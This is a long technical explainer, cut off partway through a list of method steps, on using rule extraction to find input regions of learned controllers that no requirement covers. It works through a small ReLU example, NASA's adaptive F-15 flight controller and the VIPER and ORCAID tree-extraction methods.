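# Extracting rules from learned controllers to find unspecified input regions before certification

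## What is an unspecified input region of a learned controller?

A controller is a program or device that reads measurements from a machine and sends commands back to it. Engineers traditionally write the control law, which maps measurements to commands, by hand. In a learned controller, an algorithm derives the law from examples or from trial and error in a simulator, adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well. Engineers then usually freeze those numbers and install the network. The network outputs a command for any measurements it receives, including combinations that nobody considered when specifying what the controller should do. Rule extraction is one way to find those combinations before the machine enters service. It rewrites the network as if-then statements with explicit ranges, which engineers can compare with the requirements.

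In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network entirely in simulation to turn the small satellite InnoCube, then ran it in orbit. This was the first successful in-orbit test of an AI-based attitude controller. Once a second, the network takes in 39 numbers, including the errors in pointing and rotation rate, and outputs three torque commands for the reaction wheels, whose acceleration turns the satellite. Even if each input could take only ten values, there would be 10^39 combinations. Engineers could not test all of them or write a requirement for each.

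### The basic terms

Whatever the controller steers (a satellite, an aircraft, an engine) is the *plant*, and the plant's *state* is the list of quantities that describe it at one moment, such as position and velocity. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, writes the arrangement in two lines:

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)

u_k = g(x_k, x_ref, θ)

At time step k, the network g takes the state x_k and the target x_ref and outputs the command u_k, and the plant f then moves to its next state. The network's weights, θ, are the numbers set in training. Because each command affects the next state, which in turn affects the next command, engineers treat the controller and plant together as a *closed loop*.

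The *input space* is the set of all inputs the controller can accept. In its 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a machine learning model as "a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs". Such a function has an output for every input in its input space, including inputs that no designer considered.

An *unspecified input region* is a set of inputs for which the controller gives an output but no requirement determines what that output should be. The *specification* is the set of written requirements, and the *specified range* is the set of inputs for which it defines what the controller must do. Engineers normally derive the specified range from the *operating envelope*, the speeds, altitudes, loads and weather in which they intend the machine to work. *Training data* are the real or simulated examples from which the learning algorithm set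 the weights.

In *verification and validation* (V and V), engineers check that a system meets its written requirements (verification) and that those requirements fit the system's purpose (validation). *Certification* is an authority's formal decision that a product may enter service. For learned systems, EASA (2026) looks for evidence of safe performance within a "declared operational domain" and concedes that requirements may not fully describe how such a system behaves.

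### Why the specification leaves room

Requirements for learned components are often sparse. According to Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, the expected behaviour of a network generally consists of example data. Examples fix the output at isolated points and leave it unspecified between and beyond them. This is partly by choice. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), engineers mostly turn to learning because they cannot specify the operating domain well.

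Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, had the same difficulty at Airbus Helicopters. Their network is an estimator rather than a controller, but its requirements take the usual form. It estimates a helicopter's weight at takeoff from 14 flight parameters, each with a lower and an upper bound (speed from 0 to 90 metres per second, for instance). The engineers could not write down the correct output for a particular input within those bounds, so they required an average error below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. An input can therefore lie inside the specified range even if the requirements only limit the output or set its average accuracy.

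The designers of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, computed tables that give an advisory for every point on a grid of possible encounters. Few controllers come with such tables. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) used simplified versions of the ACAS X tables in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, so they could check a network against every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong.

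The edge of the specified range is also hard to draw. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ranges of single parameters can be quite evident, but that designers can find the dependencies between parameters almost impossible to define in advance. For example, a suitable landing speed depends on the weather. If the requirements list only a range for speed and a range for wind, they include pairs of values that no designer meant to allow. The tightest convex shape around recorded data may also enclose conditions outside the true domain. Sometimes the description of the domain lacks a relevant parameter altogether, and EASA uses the word "novelty" for data that fall inside the declared domain only for that reason. Comparing rules with written ranges cannot reveal such data, because neither includes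 the missing parameter.

### A controller with one input

The problem also arises in a controller small enough to work out by hand. Its building block is the ReLU, a function common in neural networks: ReLU(x) = max(0, x), so negative numbers become zero and positive numbers pass unchanged. The controller is

u = ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 2).

Let x be the number of degrees by which an aircraft's nose has dropped below its target, and u the strength of the nose-up correction. The requirements cover x from 0 to 2, with an intended output u from 0 to 2. In that range the second term is zero and u = x, so a larger drop gets a stronger correction. Above x = 2 the second term is nonzero, and u = 6 − 2x.

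| x | ReLU(x) | 3 ReLU(x − 2) | u | Does a requirement apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | −2 | no |

The correction peaks at x = 2 and falls to zero at x = 3. Beyond 3 the command reverses, and the controller pushes a dropping nose further down. This breaks no requirement, because none applies there. The problem between 2 and 3 is easier to overlook because the output still lies between 0 and 2, but it wrongly decreases as x increases.

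### Four sets of inputs

Four sets of inputs are easy to confuse: those the specification covers, those in the training data, those that can arise in use, and those for which the controller gives an output. The last set is the whole input space. For the small controller, that is every number, while the specification covers inputs from 0 to 2. We assume the training examples also came from that range.

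The inputs that can arise in use depend on the plant and the disturbances. Suppose that each command reduces the drop by half the command's value, and that a gust then adds up to 1 degree per step. From any x between 0 and 2, the next value is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2, so the loop never leaves the specified range and the reversal never occurs. If the gusts can add 1.5 degrees, a run of them takes the drop from 2 to 2.5, then 3.5, then 5.5, and it keeps growing because the controller's commands now add to the drop. A *reachable state* is one that the loop can arrive at from a permitted start under the assumed disturbances. Assuming stronger gusts makes the region above 2 reachable, and therefore dangerous, even though the network is the same.

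Unspecified inputs that the control loop can reach deserve attention first, because the controller will act on them and nobody has decided what it should do. Those the loop cannot reach matter less, as long as the assumptions that rule them out hold. A broken sensor can violate those assumptions by delivering readings that the aircraft could never physically produce.

An input can also lie inside the specified range but be absent from the training data. A requirement then applies, but whether the controller meets it depends on how well the controller generalizes from other examples. Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to do well between their training points and fail beyond them. To allow for this, Valot and colleagues narrow the domain wherever data are sparse or the model performs badly, and add a separate function that marks the output as invalid when the input is outside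 that domain. The function is a set of rules, each a bound on one or more parameters, so this part of the specification already has the same form as extracted rules.

Conversely, training data may extend past the specification. The network then has some basis for its output, but there is no requirement to judge that output against. Engineers therefore need two separate checks on an incoming measurement. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) distinguishes *in-domain* inputs, which lie within the defined input space, from *in-distribution* inputs, which also resemble the training data.

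The mismatch between training and use has a cause particular to control. Engineers collecting data on an unstable machine need an existing controller to keep it steady, so the data cluster around calm conditions. Once the network takes part in the control, its commands change which states occur. Lippi shows that in a stabilised loop, any weight error that changes the command in a way the plant responds to shifts the states away from their ideal path by a bounded but non-zero amount.

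An input that training never included is not necessarily dangerous. *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation* (2026) measured how far a learned drone controller's inputs were from its training data during use. Most were close. The training inputs covered some trials with large tracking errors well, so distance from the data could not explain all the poor tracking. Distance from the training data is a reason to examine a region, but whether the region is dangerous has to be judged from the controller's actual output there.

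### Three findings that rules can give

A rule has an "if" part, the *antecedent*, which bounds the inputs, and a "then" part, the *conclusion*, which states the output. Suppose that some method has extracted two rules from the small controller:

- If x is between 0 and 1.2, then u is between 0 and 1.2.
- If x is between 1.5 and 2.6, then u is between 0.8 and 2.

Both rules are accurate. The antecedent of the second rule extends beyond the specified range, so the stretch from 2 to 2.6 is an unspecified input region. Darrah, Taylor and Skias proposed this comparison for a NASA flight controller in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*. They wrote that rules which violate the expected input ranges can point to areas needing "further simulation and understanding". An overrun shows that the controller is acting on inputs that no requirement covers. Engineers must decide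 what it should do there before they can call its output right or wrong.

A *gap* is a set of inputs that no rule covers, although the controller still gives an output. These two rules leave one gap between 1.2 and 1.5, where the controller behaves correctly, and another above 2.6, where the reversal occurs. An engineer who looked only for overruns would find the inputs from 2 to 2.6, see outputs within the intended limits, and miss the fault. A gap shows that the rules are incomplete, whether or not the controller behaves correctly there. It needs either more rules or direct tests of the controller on the missing inputs.

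An *out-of-range output* is an output beyond its intended limits for an input inside the specified range. The small controller has none. If training had left a weight of 1.1 on the first term, u would be 2.2 at x = 2, and an accurate rule covering that point would include outputs above 2 in its conclusion. That output would breach an existing requirement, and the remedy would be to repair the controller. No requirement covers the input x = 4, so the controller's output of −2 there is not an out-of-range output.

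Limiting the output would hide the difference without removing it. The helicopter network of Valot and colleagues ends in a layer that clamps the estimate to its permitted range. A similar layer on the small controller would change its output at x = 4 from −2 to 0. That output would be within its limits, but the nose would get no correction.

### Why testing and code review miss the region

Developers normally test a network on examples held back from training. EASA defines the ability to generalise as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training set. For the small controller, such data are new values of x between 0 and 2, and the network will get all of them right, however many are tested.

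Replacing the 3 in the controller's formula with any number c gives u = ReLU(x) − c ReLU(x − 2). The second term is zero for x between 0 and 2, so all these controllers have identical outputs on the training and test data, and the test cannot distinguish them. At x = 4 their output is 4 − 2c, which is 4 for c = 0, 2 for c = 1 and −2 for c = 3. The training examples contain no information about c, so plain gradient training, which changes a weight only when the change would affect the error on some example, leaves c at its initial value.

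Darrah and colleagues held that training and testing on similar data cannot by itself support the certification of safety-critical systems. Testing on inputs unlike the training data helps if the tester knows which inputs to try, but Christensen and colleagues note that no finite test set can certify correctness across an entire, potentially large input space. For controllers that learn by trial and error, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that some violations occur only after small errors have accumulated over many steps of the control loop.

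Conventional code review fails for a different reason. In ordinary aviation software, a reviewer can trace each requirement to a piece of design and then to lines of source code. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the source code of a learned system is the training process and the weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. The program that runs the network is a short series of multiplications and additions, which is the same for a good controller and a bad one. Valot and colleagues store the weights in a separate data file so that they can retrain the model without changing the software. An engineer could change c from 0 to 3 in the same way, without changing any line of code.

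Measurements of test coverage support this. *DeepXplore* (2017), an early study of neural network testing, ran ten randomly picked inputs through networks for tasks such as driving and recognising images. Those inputs executed every line of code in all the networks, but activated at most 34% of the neurons in any network and under 4% in the three driving networks. A reviewer could see the reversal in the small controller's two terms, but the 45 collision-avoidance networks that Clavière and colleagues studied take up about 3 megabytes, nearly all of it weights.

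## How were rules extracted from NASA's adaptive flight controller?

The idea of checking a network's rules against its written ranges comes from the Intelligent Flight Control System, a NASA flight research project of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Engineers design an ordinary flight control system around assumptions about how the aircraft responds to its control surfaces. If those surfaces suffer a major failure, the assumptions become false and the fixed control system becomes "virtually worthless", according to NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002). The researchers wanted a neural network to learn during flight how the damaged aircraft behaved, quickly enough to help the pilot land.

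The test aircraft was an NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. It had canards (small control surfaces ahead of the wing), engine nozzles that could redirect the thrust, and digital fly-by-wire controls, so the researchers could imitate failed actuators in the air. NASA's Dryden and Ames centres worked with Boeing, two universities and the Institute for Scientific Research in West Virginia, where Darrah and colleagues developed their rule extraction method. Verification was an objective from the start, because conventional assurance methods do not account for software that changes after delivery.

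### Two networks in one control system

The control system needed the aircraft's *stability and control derivatives*. Each derivative measures how much a force or turning moment on the aircraft changes with a variable such as the position of a control surface or the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The derivatives change with speed, altitude and damage to the aircraft.

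In the first version of the system, GEN1, a pre-trained network supplied derivatives learned from wind-tunnel data, and its weights stayed fixed in flight. A separate algorithm estimated the actual derivatives from the aircraft's response. Another network, the *dynamic cell structure* (DCS), learned the differences between the two sets of derivatives and stored them by flight condition. If the wind-tunnel value of a derivative were 0.40 and the in-flight estimate were 0.34, the DCS would learn a correction of −0.06, and the control algorithm would use 0.34 the next time the aircraft flew at that speed and altitude. A wrong correction leads the control algorithm to issue wrong commands, even though the DCS does not move the control surfaces itself.

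Jorgensen (1997), in *Direct Adaptive Aircraft Control Using Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, described the DCS for the F-15 and tested it in simulation under conditions that included a locked tail surface, a sensor fault and turbulence. In the first flight tests, 15 flights in spring 1999, NASA left out the DCS and tested only the parts that do not learn. The tests covered speeds between Mach 0.6 and 0.9 at 15,000 feet and between Mach 0.85 and 1.4 at 35,000 feet (Mach 1 is the speed of sound).

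The DCS flew in 2003. NASA (2003) reported that the team met its research objectives, but described the estimation algorithm as "passive". Skytrailer, a website, adds that GEN1 flew "in an open loop", which would mean that the learned corrections did not affect the commands. If so, the flights tested whether the network could learn derivatives in the air, but not how the aircraft would behave when it relied on them.

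NASA already had a list of checks for the pre-trained network. In *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) advised engineers to compare the network's derivatives with valid ranges, look for gaps in the wind-tunnel data and examine the curve between data points for unexpected jumps. NASA was still looking for methods for networks that learn in flight, and rule extraction was one candidate.

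### How the network divides up its inputs

The DCS is a *self-organising map*, a network in which each neuron has a position in the input space. For example, a neuron might be at Mach 0.75, 20,000 feet and an angle of attack of 2 degrees. When an input v arrives, the network finds the *best matching unit*, which is the neuron whose position w is closest to v. The output depends on which neuron that is. A neuron's *Voronoi cell* is the set of inputs that are closer to it than to any other neuron.

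An input v belongs to the cell of neuron i if, for every other neuron j,

|v − w_i| ≤ |v − w_j|.

Squaring both sides and cancelling |v|² gives

2(w_j − w_i) · v ≤ |w_j|² − |w_i|².

The left side is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the border between two cells is straight. It lies halfway between their neurons and is usually slanted. Every possible input has a nearest neuron, so the cells fill the whole input space and the outer ones extend without limit.

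Two learning rules change this map. The *Kohonen rule* moves the nearest neuron, and the neurons connected to it, towards each new input:

Δw_nearest = ε₁(v − w_nearest)

Δw_neighbour = ε₂(v − w_neighbour)

The constants ε₁ and ε₂ set the size of the steps. If two connected neurons are at Mach 0.75 and 0.85, with ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.01, an input at Mach 0.79 moves the nearer neuron to 0.754 and the other to 0.8494. The border between their cells shifts from 0.80 to about 0.8017, so an input at Mach 0.801, which was in the higher neuron's cell, now falls in the lower neuron's cell.

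The *Hebbian rule* determines which neurons are connected. For each input, it sets the connection between the two neurons nearest the input to 1 and multiplies the other connections by a forgetting constant α. It deletes any connection that falls below a threshold θ. With α = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, an unused connection disappears after 22 inputs.

The network can also grow. *DCS-Neural-Network Program for Aircraft Control and Testing*, a NASA software description, explains that the program inserts neurons according to accumulated error. Darrah and colleagues worried that a network so free to change could settle into a poor or even wrong configuration. They suggested repeating the rule extraction to follow how the network changes as it learns, since each set of rules describes it only at the moment of extraction.

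### From cells to boxes

Darrah and colleagues adapted their algorithm from LREX, a method for a related type of network. It has four steps:

1. Train the DCS, and record which neuron is nearest to each training input.
2. Group the inputs that share a nearest neuron.
3. In each group, find the smallest and largest value of every input variable. Join these ranges with AND to form the antecedent.
4. Write the conclusion. If the network sorts inputs into categories, this is the category for that neuron. If it computes numbers, the conclusion gives the smallest and largest value of each output.

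The extraction produces one rule per cell. Each rule's antecedent is a box with sides parallel to the input axes, which is easy to read because it bounds each variable separately. The box only approximates the cell because the cell has slanted sides.

A network with two inputs, x and y, is enough to see the errors. Put neuron A at (0, 0) and neuron B at (2, 2). By the inequality above, A's cell contains every input for which x + y is at most 2. Suppose that the training inputs nearest to A are (0, 0), (1.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.5), and those nearest to B are (1.2, 1.3) and (2.3, 2). The algorithm gives these boxes:

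| Neuron | Range of x | Range of y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
| B | 1.2 to 2.3 | 1.3 to 2 |

The input (1.4, 1.4) is nearest to B but lies in both boxes, so two rules apply to it and one is wrong. The input (1.9, 0) is nearest to A but lies in neither box, so it is in a gap. Elsarrar (2019), in *Rule Extraction and Insertion to Improve the Performance*, a dissertation on the same algorithm, acknowledges that the boxes can overlap and extend into other cells, though less often when there are many variables.

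### Tests on flowers and on simulated flight

Darrah and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a standard data set of 150 iris flowers, which gives each flower's species and four measurements of its petals and sepals. They split the flowers at random into five groups of 30, trained the network on four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. One rule assigned a flower to the species *virginica* if its petals were 4.8 to 6.9 centimetres long and its other three measurements were within set ranges.

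Over the five rounds, the rules and the network agreed on 82% of the 150 flowers and disagreed on the other 27. The percentage measures *fidelity*, or how closely the rules reproduce the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. It does not separate flowers that no rule covered from flowers that a rule assigned to the wrong species. This matters because a wrong rule, unlike a gap, misleads anyone who relies on it.

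Elsarrar's later tests, which measured coverage separately, used the DCS to classify 3,058 records of American counties by death rate. In one early run, with four variables about access to services, the rules were right about every county they classified, but the network and the rules both classified only 0.7% of the data, about 21 counties. The boxes are built to enclose every training input, so gaps alone are unlikely to explain such a low share. Overlapping boxes with conflicting conclusions are a more likely cause. Elsarrar attributed part of the problem to variables on very different scales, and after rescaling them the share rose to 31%. High accuracy or agreement therefore means little unless the share of inputs classified is also known.

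For the flight controller, Darrah and colleagues took data from an F-15 simulator at West Virginia University. The data had seven input variables and 26 outputs, which they divided among five DCS networks, one for each aerodynamic coefficient. They published no accuracy figure for the rules. Because the outputs were continuous, they couldn't count correct classifications, so they planned to measure how much of the input domain the rules covered and how far the edges of the boxes were from the edges of the cells.

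### Working through the three flight rules

Darrah and colleagues published three rules from the network for pitching moment, the turning force that raises or lowers the nose. The network's inputs are Mach number, altitude, angle of attack and sideslip (the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side). One of its outputs, cma, is the change in pitching moment with angle of attack.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
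|---|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.73926 to 0.7738 | 0.77404 to 0.78946 | 0.78455 to 0.8178 |
| Altitude (feet) | 20,271 to 21,234 | 19,860 to 20,264 | 19,206 to 19,999 |
| Angle of attack | 2.1508 to 2.4619 | 1.8323 to 2.1414 | 1.2545 to 1.8311 |
| Sideslip | −0.079 to 0.004 | −0.022 to 0.021 | −0.208 to 0.649 |
| Output cma | 0.346 to 0.409 | 0.406 to 0.478 | 0.274 to 0.405 |

Mach 0.7739 falls in a gap between the top of cell 1 and the bottom of cell 2, and no printed rule covers it at any altitude. The network still gives an output there, because some neuron is always nearest to the input. The gap is 0.00024 wide and exists because no training input fell in it. An accelerating aircraft would cross it in an instant.

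Larger gaps appear when the variables are taken together. As the Mach number rises from cell to cell, altitude and angle of attack fall, as they might in a single shallow descent, so the boxes form a staircase with uncovered space on both sides. For example, at Mach 0.76 and 20,000 feet with an angle of attack of 2, the Mach number fits cell 1 and the other two values fit cell 2, but no rule includes all three. By volume, the three rules cover only about 8% of the smallest box that encloses them, though other cells of the same network may cover some of the rest. An engineer who checked each variable's range separately would miss almost all of these gaps.

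Darrah and colleagues suggested also checking the rules' conclusions by examining whether the derivatives change smoothly from one region to the next, which a designer may expect even if no document requires it. The cma ranges of cells 1 and 2 overlap slightly, and those of cells 2 and 3 almost touch. The change could therefore be smooth, but the ranges don't establish this because they give only the extremes within each cell. In cell 3, cma could jump by as much as 0.13 between two neighbouring inputs without changing the rule.

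Two other outputs, cmds and cmq, are exactly zero in all three rules. By the usual notation, cmq is the change in pitching moment with pitch rate, and cmds is the response of pitching moment to a control surface. If these outputs are corrections, as in the flight system, the zeros may mean that the wind-tunnel values needed no correction in the conditions these rules cover, or that the simulated manoeuvres never moved the aircraft in a way that would reveal an error. An engineer cannot tell which from the rules alone, but can use them to identify what to investigate.

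### Comparing the rules with the requirements

The project had two documents to check the rules against, a software and interface requirements specification and an interface control document. Darrah and colleagues proposed comparing the input ranges in the specification with the rules' antecedents, and the expected outputs with the rules' conclusions.

They described one way a rule might overrun the specified range. A DCS usually starts with two neurons, and a programmer might reasonably place both at zero. The intended range excludes zero for both Mach number and altitude, so these neurons could distort the cells and let the network accept values outside the specification. A rule that includes zero for either variable is therefore an easy warning sign to spot.

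The project planned to simulate damage in flight and let the network adapt. Some of these simulated failures could also drive the network's learning beyond the expected input ranges, and the network might keep what it had learned after the failure ended. The advice was to simulate and understand any such region before the project went further.

Darrah and colleagues proposed this process but did not report any region that the comparison had revealed and engineers had then simulated and resolved. Their flight rules came from simulator data, and GEN1 had already completed its flights when the paper appeared. The case is evidence that engineers could extract readable rules from a network of this type, but it is unknown whether the rules would have led them to a fault on the aircraft.

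### Why box rules can miss the stray neuron

The stray neuron at zero is a good test of the method, and the printed algorithm can fail it. For example, a network might have neurons at Mach 0, 0.75 and 0.80, with all its training inputs between Mach 0.60 and 0.90. The borders between the cells would then be halfway between neighbouring neurons, at 0.375 and 0.775.

| Neuron | Inputs in its cell | Range in its box rule |
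|---|---|---|
| Mach 0 | everything below 0.375 | no rule |
| Mach 0.75 | 0.375 to 0.775 | about 0.60 to 0.775 |
| Mach 0.80 | everything above 0.775 | about 0.775 to 0.90 |

The neuron at zero determines the output for everything below Mach 0.375. No training input is that slow, so the algorithm has no values to calculate a minimum and maximum from, and it writes no rule for that neuron. The neuron at 0.80 also determines the output at Mach 2, but its box stops at Mach 0.90. If the specified range is Mach 0.60 to 0.90, every box lies inside it and the comparison reveals no problem.

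More training would not help. The neurons at 0.75 and 0.80 are the two nearest to every input in this example, so the Hebbian rule keeps renewing the connection between them, while any connection to the neuron at zero lapses. The Kohonen rule moves only the nearest neuron and its connected neighbours, so the neuron at zero stays where it is once its connections have lapsed.

Box rules can reveal an overrun only if the recorded inputs extend past the specified range, as can happen when a simulated failure pushes the aircraft outside its normal envelope. Otherwise, the unspecified region shows up as a gap. With a DCS, an engineer can avoid this limit by reading the neurons' positions directly and computing the borders between them. A neuron at Mach 0 is easy to spot in a list of positions, even if no input ever came near it.

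### Exact rules and their cost

In 2005 the West Virginia researchers developed a geometric algorithm that extracts rules that agree with a trained DCS 100% of the time. Elsarrar describes these rules as deterministic and complete enough to run in place of the fixed network, but hard for people to understand.

An exact description of a Voronoi cell needs *oblique rules*, whose conditions limit weighted sums of inputs instead of one input at a time. In a network with 15 neurons and four inputs, one cell can have up to 14 borders. Each border takes four weights and a limit, so the antecedent of a single rule can contain 70 numbers, compared with eight for a box. Darrah and colleagues warned in 2004 that an exact description of the cells might be no easier to understand than the network's own weights. Engineers can use both kinds of rule by reading the boxes first and then refining them with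 the exact rules.

Exact rules also change the comparison with the specification, because the outer cells have no outer limit and so at least one rule extends beyond any finite specified range. That rule is correct, since the network does produce an output there, but extending beyond the range no longer distinguishes a well-behaved network from a bad one. Engineers must then check what the network outputs in the unspecified region and whether the aircraft can reach that region.

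In *Rule extraction as a formal method for the verification and validation*, Taylor and Darrah (2005) argued that rule extraction is a *formal method*, a technique from logic and discrete mathematics for specifying and checking software. It turns a network into logical statements that engineers can examine more thoroughly than its weights. The 2004 paper had already suggested passing the rules to a *model checker*, a program that searches all the states of a model for violations of a stated property.

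A proof about the extracted rules applies to the network only where the two agree, so the argument is sound for rules that match the network exactly but much weaker for box rules. At the fidelity measured in the iris test, nearly one input in five would fall outside the proof. Because the DCS learns in flight, even a proof from exact rules holds only until the weights next change. Darrah and Taylor (2011), in *Rule Extraction to Understand Changes in an Adaptive System*, later aimed for a practical software tool that would extract rules from a trained network and monitor its state.

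### Safety criteria and rules inserted before training

A safety argument needs more than a readable network, and two computer scientists at the University of York tried to set out the rest. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed four goals for any network in a safety-critical role:

- It performs the intended function, or a safe part of it.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, including while it learns.
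- It tolerates faults in its inputs.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

Their definitions are close to the distinction between unspecified inputs and out-of-range outputs. They count any input outside the specified set as a fault, and they call an output hazardous if it falls outside a specified set or contradicts the target function. Their goal for input faults is that the network either detects and suppresses them or handles them safely. They treat this goal as optional, depending on the application, but it seems necessary for a controller that can reach unspecified inputs.

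Kurd and Kelly also held that the evidence for the first goal should come from inside the network. *Decompositional* methods derive the network's behaviour from its neurons and weights, while *pedagogical* methods infer it from inputs and outputs alone, which they considered insufficient. The 2004 algorithm has elements of both. It uses the network's neurons to group the data but takes the edges of each box from the data, and it misses the stray neuron at those edges. Kurd and Kelly also suggested allowing learning during development and stopping it before use. This would keep extracted rules valid but prevent the controller from adapting to damage, which was the purpose of the NASA project.

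Kurd and Kelly later developed a lifecycle with their colleague Jim Austin for networks that start from written knowledge. Developers first write their knowledge as rules, translate the rules into a network, train it, and then extract rules again to see what training has changed. The requirements would then exist before training, in the same form as the rules extracted afterwards. Elsarrar built a version of this for the DCS in 2019. The method places a starting neuron at the centre of each box rule instead of beginning with two random neurons.

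The two tests used iris and county data, not a controller. On the iris data, the network's average accuracy over ten trainings rose from 92.4% to 94.7%, and that of its extracted rules rose from 90.2% to 94.2%. However, the starting rules resembled ones that Elsarrar had extracted from earlier networks and did not come from a botanist, so the gain may partly reflect previous training. The county data offered a fairer test because an expert on mortality wrote the rules. The network's accuracy rose from 65.2% to 71.2% with all 12 of the expert's variables, but fell by one percentage point with only the four access variables.

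Even before training starts, the network may not follow the inserted rules, because it keeps only the centre of each one. One of the expert's variables was a rate of religious membership, with ranges of 0 to 38.71 for high mortality, 38.71 to 62.49 for average and 62.49 to 192.46 for low. The centres of these ranges are about 19.4, 50.6 and 127.5. On this variable alone, a county with a rate of 75 belongs in the low-mortality range, but the network would class its mortality as average because the nearest centre is 50.6. An engineer who inserted a flight controller's specified ranges in this way would still have to check whether the network followed them.

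## How are rules learned from a controller's recorded behaviour, and what do they miss?

Darrah and colleagues could sort their data by neuron because every neuron in a DCS has a position in the input space. Most learned controllers are layered networks whose neurons have no such position. Engineers can still extract rules from these networks by recording inputs and the controller's output for each one, then fitting a simpler model, called a *surrogate*, to the pairs. If the surrogate is a decision tree, each path from root to leaf is an if-then rule.

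### Black-box and weight-reading methods

Researchers have published methods for extracting rules from neural networks since 1988. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and found 81 distinct methods. It lists pedagogical methods, which treat the network as a black box, decompositional methods, which analyse its weights, and *eclectic* methods, which examine the neurons but produce rules that link inputs directly to outputs. The NASA algorithm is an eclectic method.

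Engineers can apply a pedagogical method to any controller they can run, even if a supplier withholds the weights, but the rules are then based only on the inputs they try. The weights determine the output for every input, so a method that analyses the weights could in principle describe untried inputs too. That search can take a lot of computation, because a single neuron with n two-valued inputs has up to 2^n combinations to check. El Mekkaoui and colleagues add that most existing methods are designed for inputs with a few discrete values, whereas a controller's measurements are usually continuous.

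Many learned controllers come from *reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm improves the control law, or *policy*, by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 works that fit a surrogate to such a policy, half of which use decision trees.

### VIPER: fitting a tree to a controller

A tree fitted only to the controller's own runs has a weakness. Its small errors take the plant into states that the controller never visited. The tree has no examples there, so its errors grow. An earlier algorithm, DAgger, counters this by running the tree, recording the states it reaches and adding the network's action in each of them to the training data. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also takes account of how much a wrong action would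 cost:

1. Run the network in a simulator and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the network's action.
3. Weight each state by the cost of the worst mistake there.
4. Draw a sample in which heavily weighted states appear more often, and fit a decision tree to it.
5. Run the tree, add the states it visits to the data, and repeat from step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

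The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a).

V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a and then continues as usual. Suppose a network balancing a pole can expect 150 more points. With the worst push, it might lose 1 point if the pole is upright, but all 150 if the pole is about to fall. The second state then appears 150 times as often in the sample.

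Counting how often the extracted rules agree with the controller would give every state equal weight, regardless of how much a wrong action there reduces the reward. Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which one policy differs from the best policy in a single state and receives no reward, while another differs in almost every state and receives nearly the full reward.

VIPER was tested on two versions of the video game Pong, a cart that balances a pole, and the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. The *return* is the total reward in one run.

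| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

DAgger needed a decision tree with 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score on Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER needed. An engineer could read the tree for cart-pole at a glance, but not the one for half-cheetah.

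Bastani and colleagues then used Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to look for a way the toy Pong tree could lose. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. Z3 proved that the tree never loses if it has an extra node at the top or if the paddle is slightly longer. Z3 also proved that a cart-pole tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics.

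The original Pong network did not have the fault that Z3 found in the tree, although the researchers could not rule out others. This difference matters less if engineers install the tree in place of the network, as VIPER's designers intended, because the proofs and faults then apply to the controller in use. If they install the network and use the tree only to describe it, either can have faults that the other lacks.

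### ORCAID: slanted splits and linear laws

VIPER's trees test one input at a time and give a fixed action in each leaf. They need many leaves to imitate a controller whose output varies smoothly, which is one reason for the size of the half-cheetah tree. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, use oblique rules and put a linear law in each leaf instead. Their method has seven steps:

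1. Run the network for 1,000 to 100,000 steps and record the states, with each continuous input on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Group the states into clusters. A controller spends much of its time in a few conditions, and clustering stops these from dominating the data.
3. Choose cluster centres at random, add random noise to their continuous inputs, and compute the network's output at each new point.
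4. Build a tree from oblique splits. The algorithm tries many random planes through the sampled points and keeps the one that lets separate linear laws fit best on its two sides. If the error is still too high, it adjusts the plane further.
5. Fit a linear law to each output in each leaf, and drop any input that hardly improves the fit.
6. Merge neighbouring leaves if one law fits both well enough.
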